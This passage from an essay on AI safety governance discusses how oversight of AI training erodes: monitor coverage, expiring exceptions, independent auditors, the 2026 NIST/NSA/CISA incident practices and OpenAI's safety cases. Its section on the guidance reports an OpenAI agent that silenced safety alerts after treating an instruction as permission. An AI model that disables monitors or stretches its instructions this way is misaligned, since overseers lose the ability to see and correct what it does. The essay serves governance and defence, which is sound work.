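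An independent reviewer adds another salary to the budget and may know less about the system than its builders do. Independence is also much less useful if reviewers depend on the project for all their evidence, as NASA's did before the Challenger accident.

### Records that an outsider can check

Operators could detect much of the drift in a monitoring system by tracking its coverage, the time from an alert to action, and the number and age of its exceptions. Coverage needs a stated denominator, as OpenAI's figure for coding traffic showed. The time to action shows whether people still respond to alerts, and old exceptions show where a temporary arrangement has become normal.

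Publishing figures doesn't always improve safety. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their hygiene grades. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the evidence and found no benefit. They attributed the apparent fall largely to a salmonella outbreak before grading began. The Gujarat experiment suggests that checking matters more than publication alone, since its auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

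Detailed records can help an attacker find the gaps in a monitor, so a company may reasonably show some of them only to an auditor. Staff may also start working to improve the figures, for example by closing alerts without reading them to shorten the average response time. An auditor would have to read a sample of closed alerts to detect this.

### What AI developers have adopted

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers most of these conditions in some form. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and recommends drills, severity scores and tests of the controls before use. It also advises developers to use AI systems for these tests only where an agent that strayed outside its task could not harm critical systems.

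According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, and developers should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that, before a restart, the developer should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, and record the risk it has accepted.

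The guidance is weaker on expiry and independence. National Law Review covers all ten practices without mentioning a time limit on exceptions. It also notes that one risk assessment may cover several runs, which saves work but could leave an old assessment in place after the model has changed. Senior leaders answer for a late release, so their approval is no substitute for a technical authority's. The guidance does recommend outside auditors, but the developer would choose them, much as the factories in Gujarat chose theirs.

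The guidance also leaves room for reinterpretation. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls. The OpenAI agent that silenced safety alerts in October seems to fit, since nobody had told it to. But it had treated a real instruction as permission, and a company reluctant to report the event might call the action instructed or insignificant. NIST, NSA and CISA leave a common severity score for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, also lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas that still need work.

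All ten practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That could give the practices some force in lawsuits and contracts, though no court has to accept the lawyers' view.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, whereas OpenAI's proposal applies the idea during training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning and not deployment. The proposal's guidelines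 include keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can edit and automatically pausing a run after a serious alert.

OpenAI says part of this was in force by November, including the safety cases that Raj describes for research jobs with agents. The Insider adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room, which is a direct control on bypasses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says only that OpenAI's advisory group and a board committee "may" review the decision.

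An approved safety case can still be a bad one. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. OpenAI acknowledged in September that safety cases for AI could not easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, and called them an "aspirational north star". Six weeks later, it was requiring them for ordinary research jobs. Some of those documents may well be closer to the structured documentation it had described as the minimum.

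OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% of computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A research team that loses that much will have a reason to ask for exemptions, so it matters who grants them and when they expire.

Outsiders can check little of this so far. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. The outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November could fill part of the gap, but there are limits on what they may see and publish.

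Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that companies, including its competitors, should have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. Companies would have to validate their safeguards again when it matters most, and common standards would keep a careful company from falling behind because of its caution. But the proposal does not settle how the rules would be enforced. It would also measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

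### Protecting a bad rule

Strict protection can also preserve a requirement that was wrong from the start or has gone out of date, as the old smoke alarm standard had. Rules that are hard to change also encourage workarounds. If officially silencing a faulty alarm takes three signatures and unplugging it takes ten seconds, someone will unplug it, and the log will have no record of it. On this view, a company would do better to trust experienced staff and accept some untidiness.

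The objection is right about rigid rules, but the seven conditions allow a rule to change as long as somebody changes it openly, with a reason, a date and a new test. Rules can even allow people to break them. US aviation law lets a pilot break any flight rule to the extent that an emergency requires, and the pilot must send the regulator a written report if asked. The pilot can act at once, and the regulator can still find out whether the rule needs changing.

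This works only if the official route is quick enough that people will use it. A company could let staff grant short exceptions on the spot and reserve slower approval for permanent ones. It could also make thresholds fairly easy to adjust and the duty itself much harder to rewrite. Explaining a change openly doesn't guarantee that it's a good one, either. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its pause commitment, but the policy still lost a protection.

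| Condition | Change it guards against | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Thresholds and exceptions that nobody decided on | Weak: accident reports and firms' own opinions |
| Expiring bypasses | Temporary silences that become permanent | Moderate: accident investigations and long engineering practice |
| Planted cases | A decline in detection that a clean record hides | Strong for measuring detection, weaker for preventing harm |
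| New tests after a change | A monitor that no longer suits what it watches | Strong that old results can mislead, weak on how much testing is enough |
| Stopping by default | Reinterpretation under pressure when the evidence is unclear | Moderate: well-documented accidents, chosen in hindsight |
| Independence | Waivers from people who gain by granting them | Strong: a randomised trial, though of pollution audits |
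| Checkable records | Drift that outsiders can't see | Mixed: repeated measurements helped, public grades may not have |
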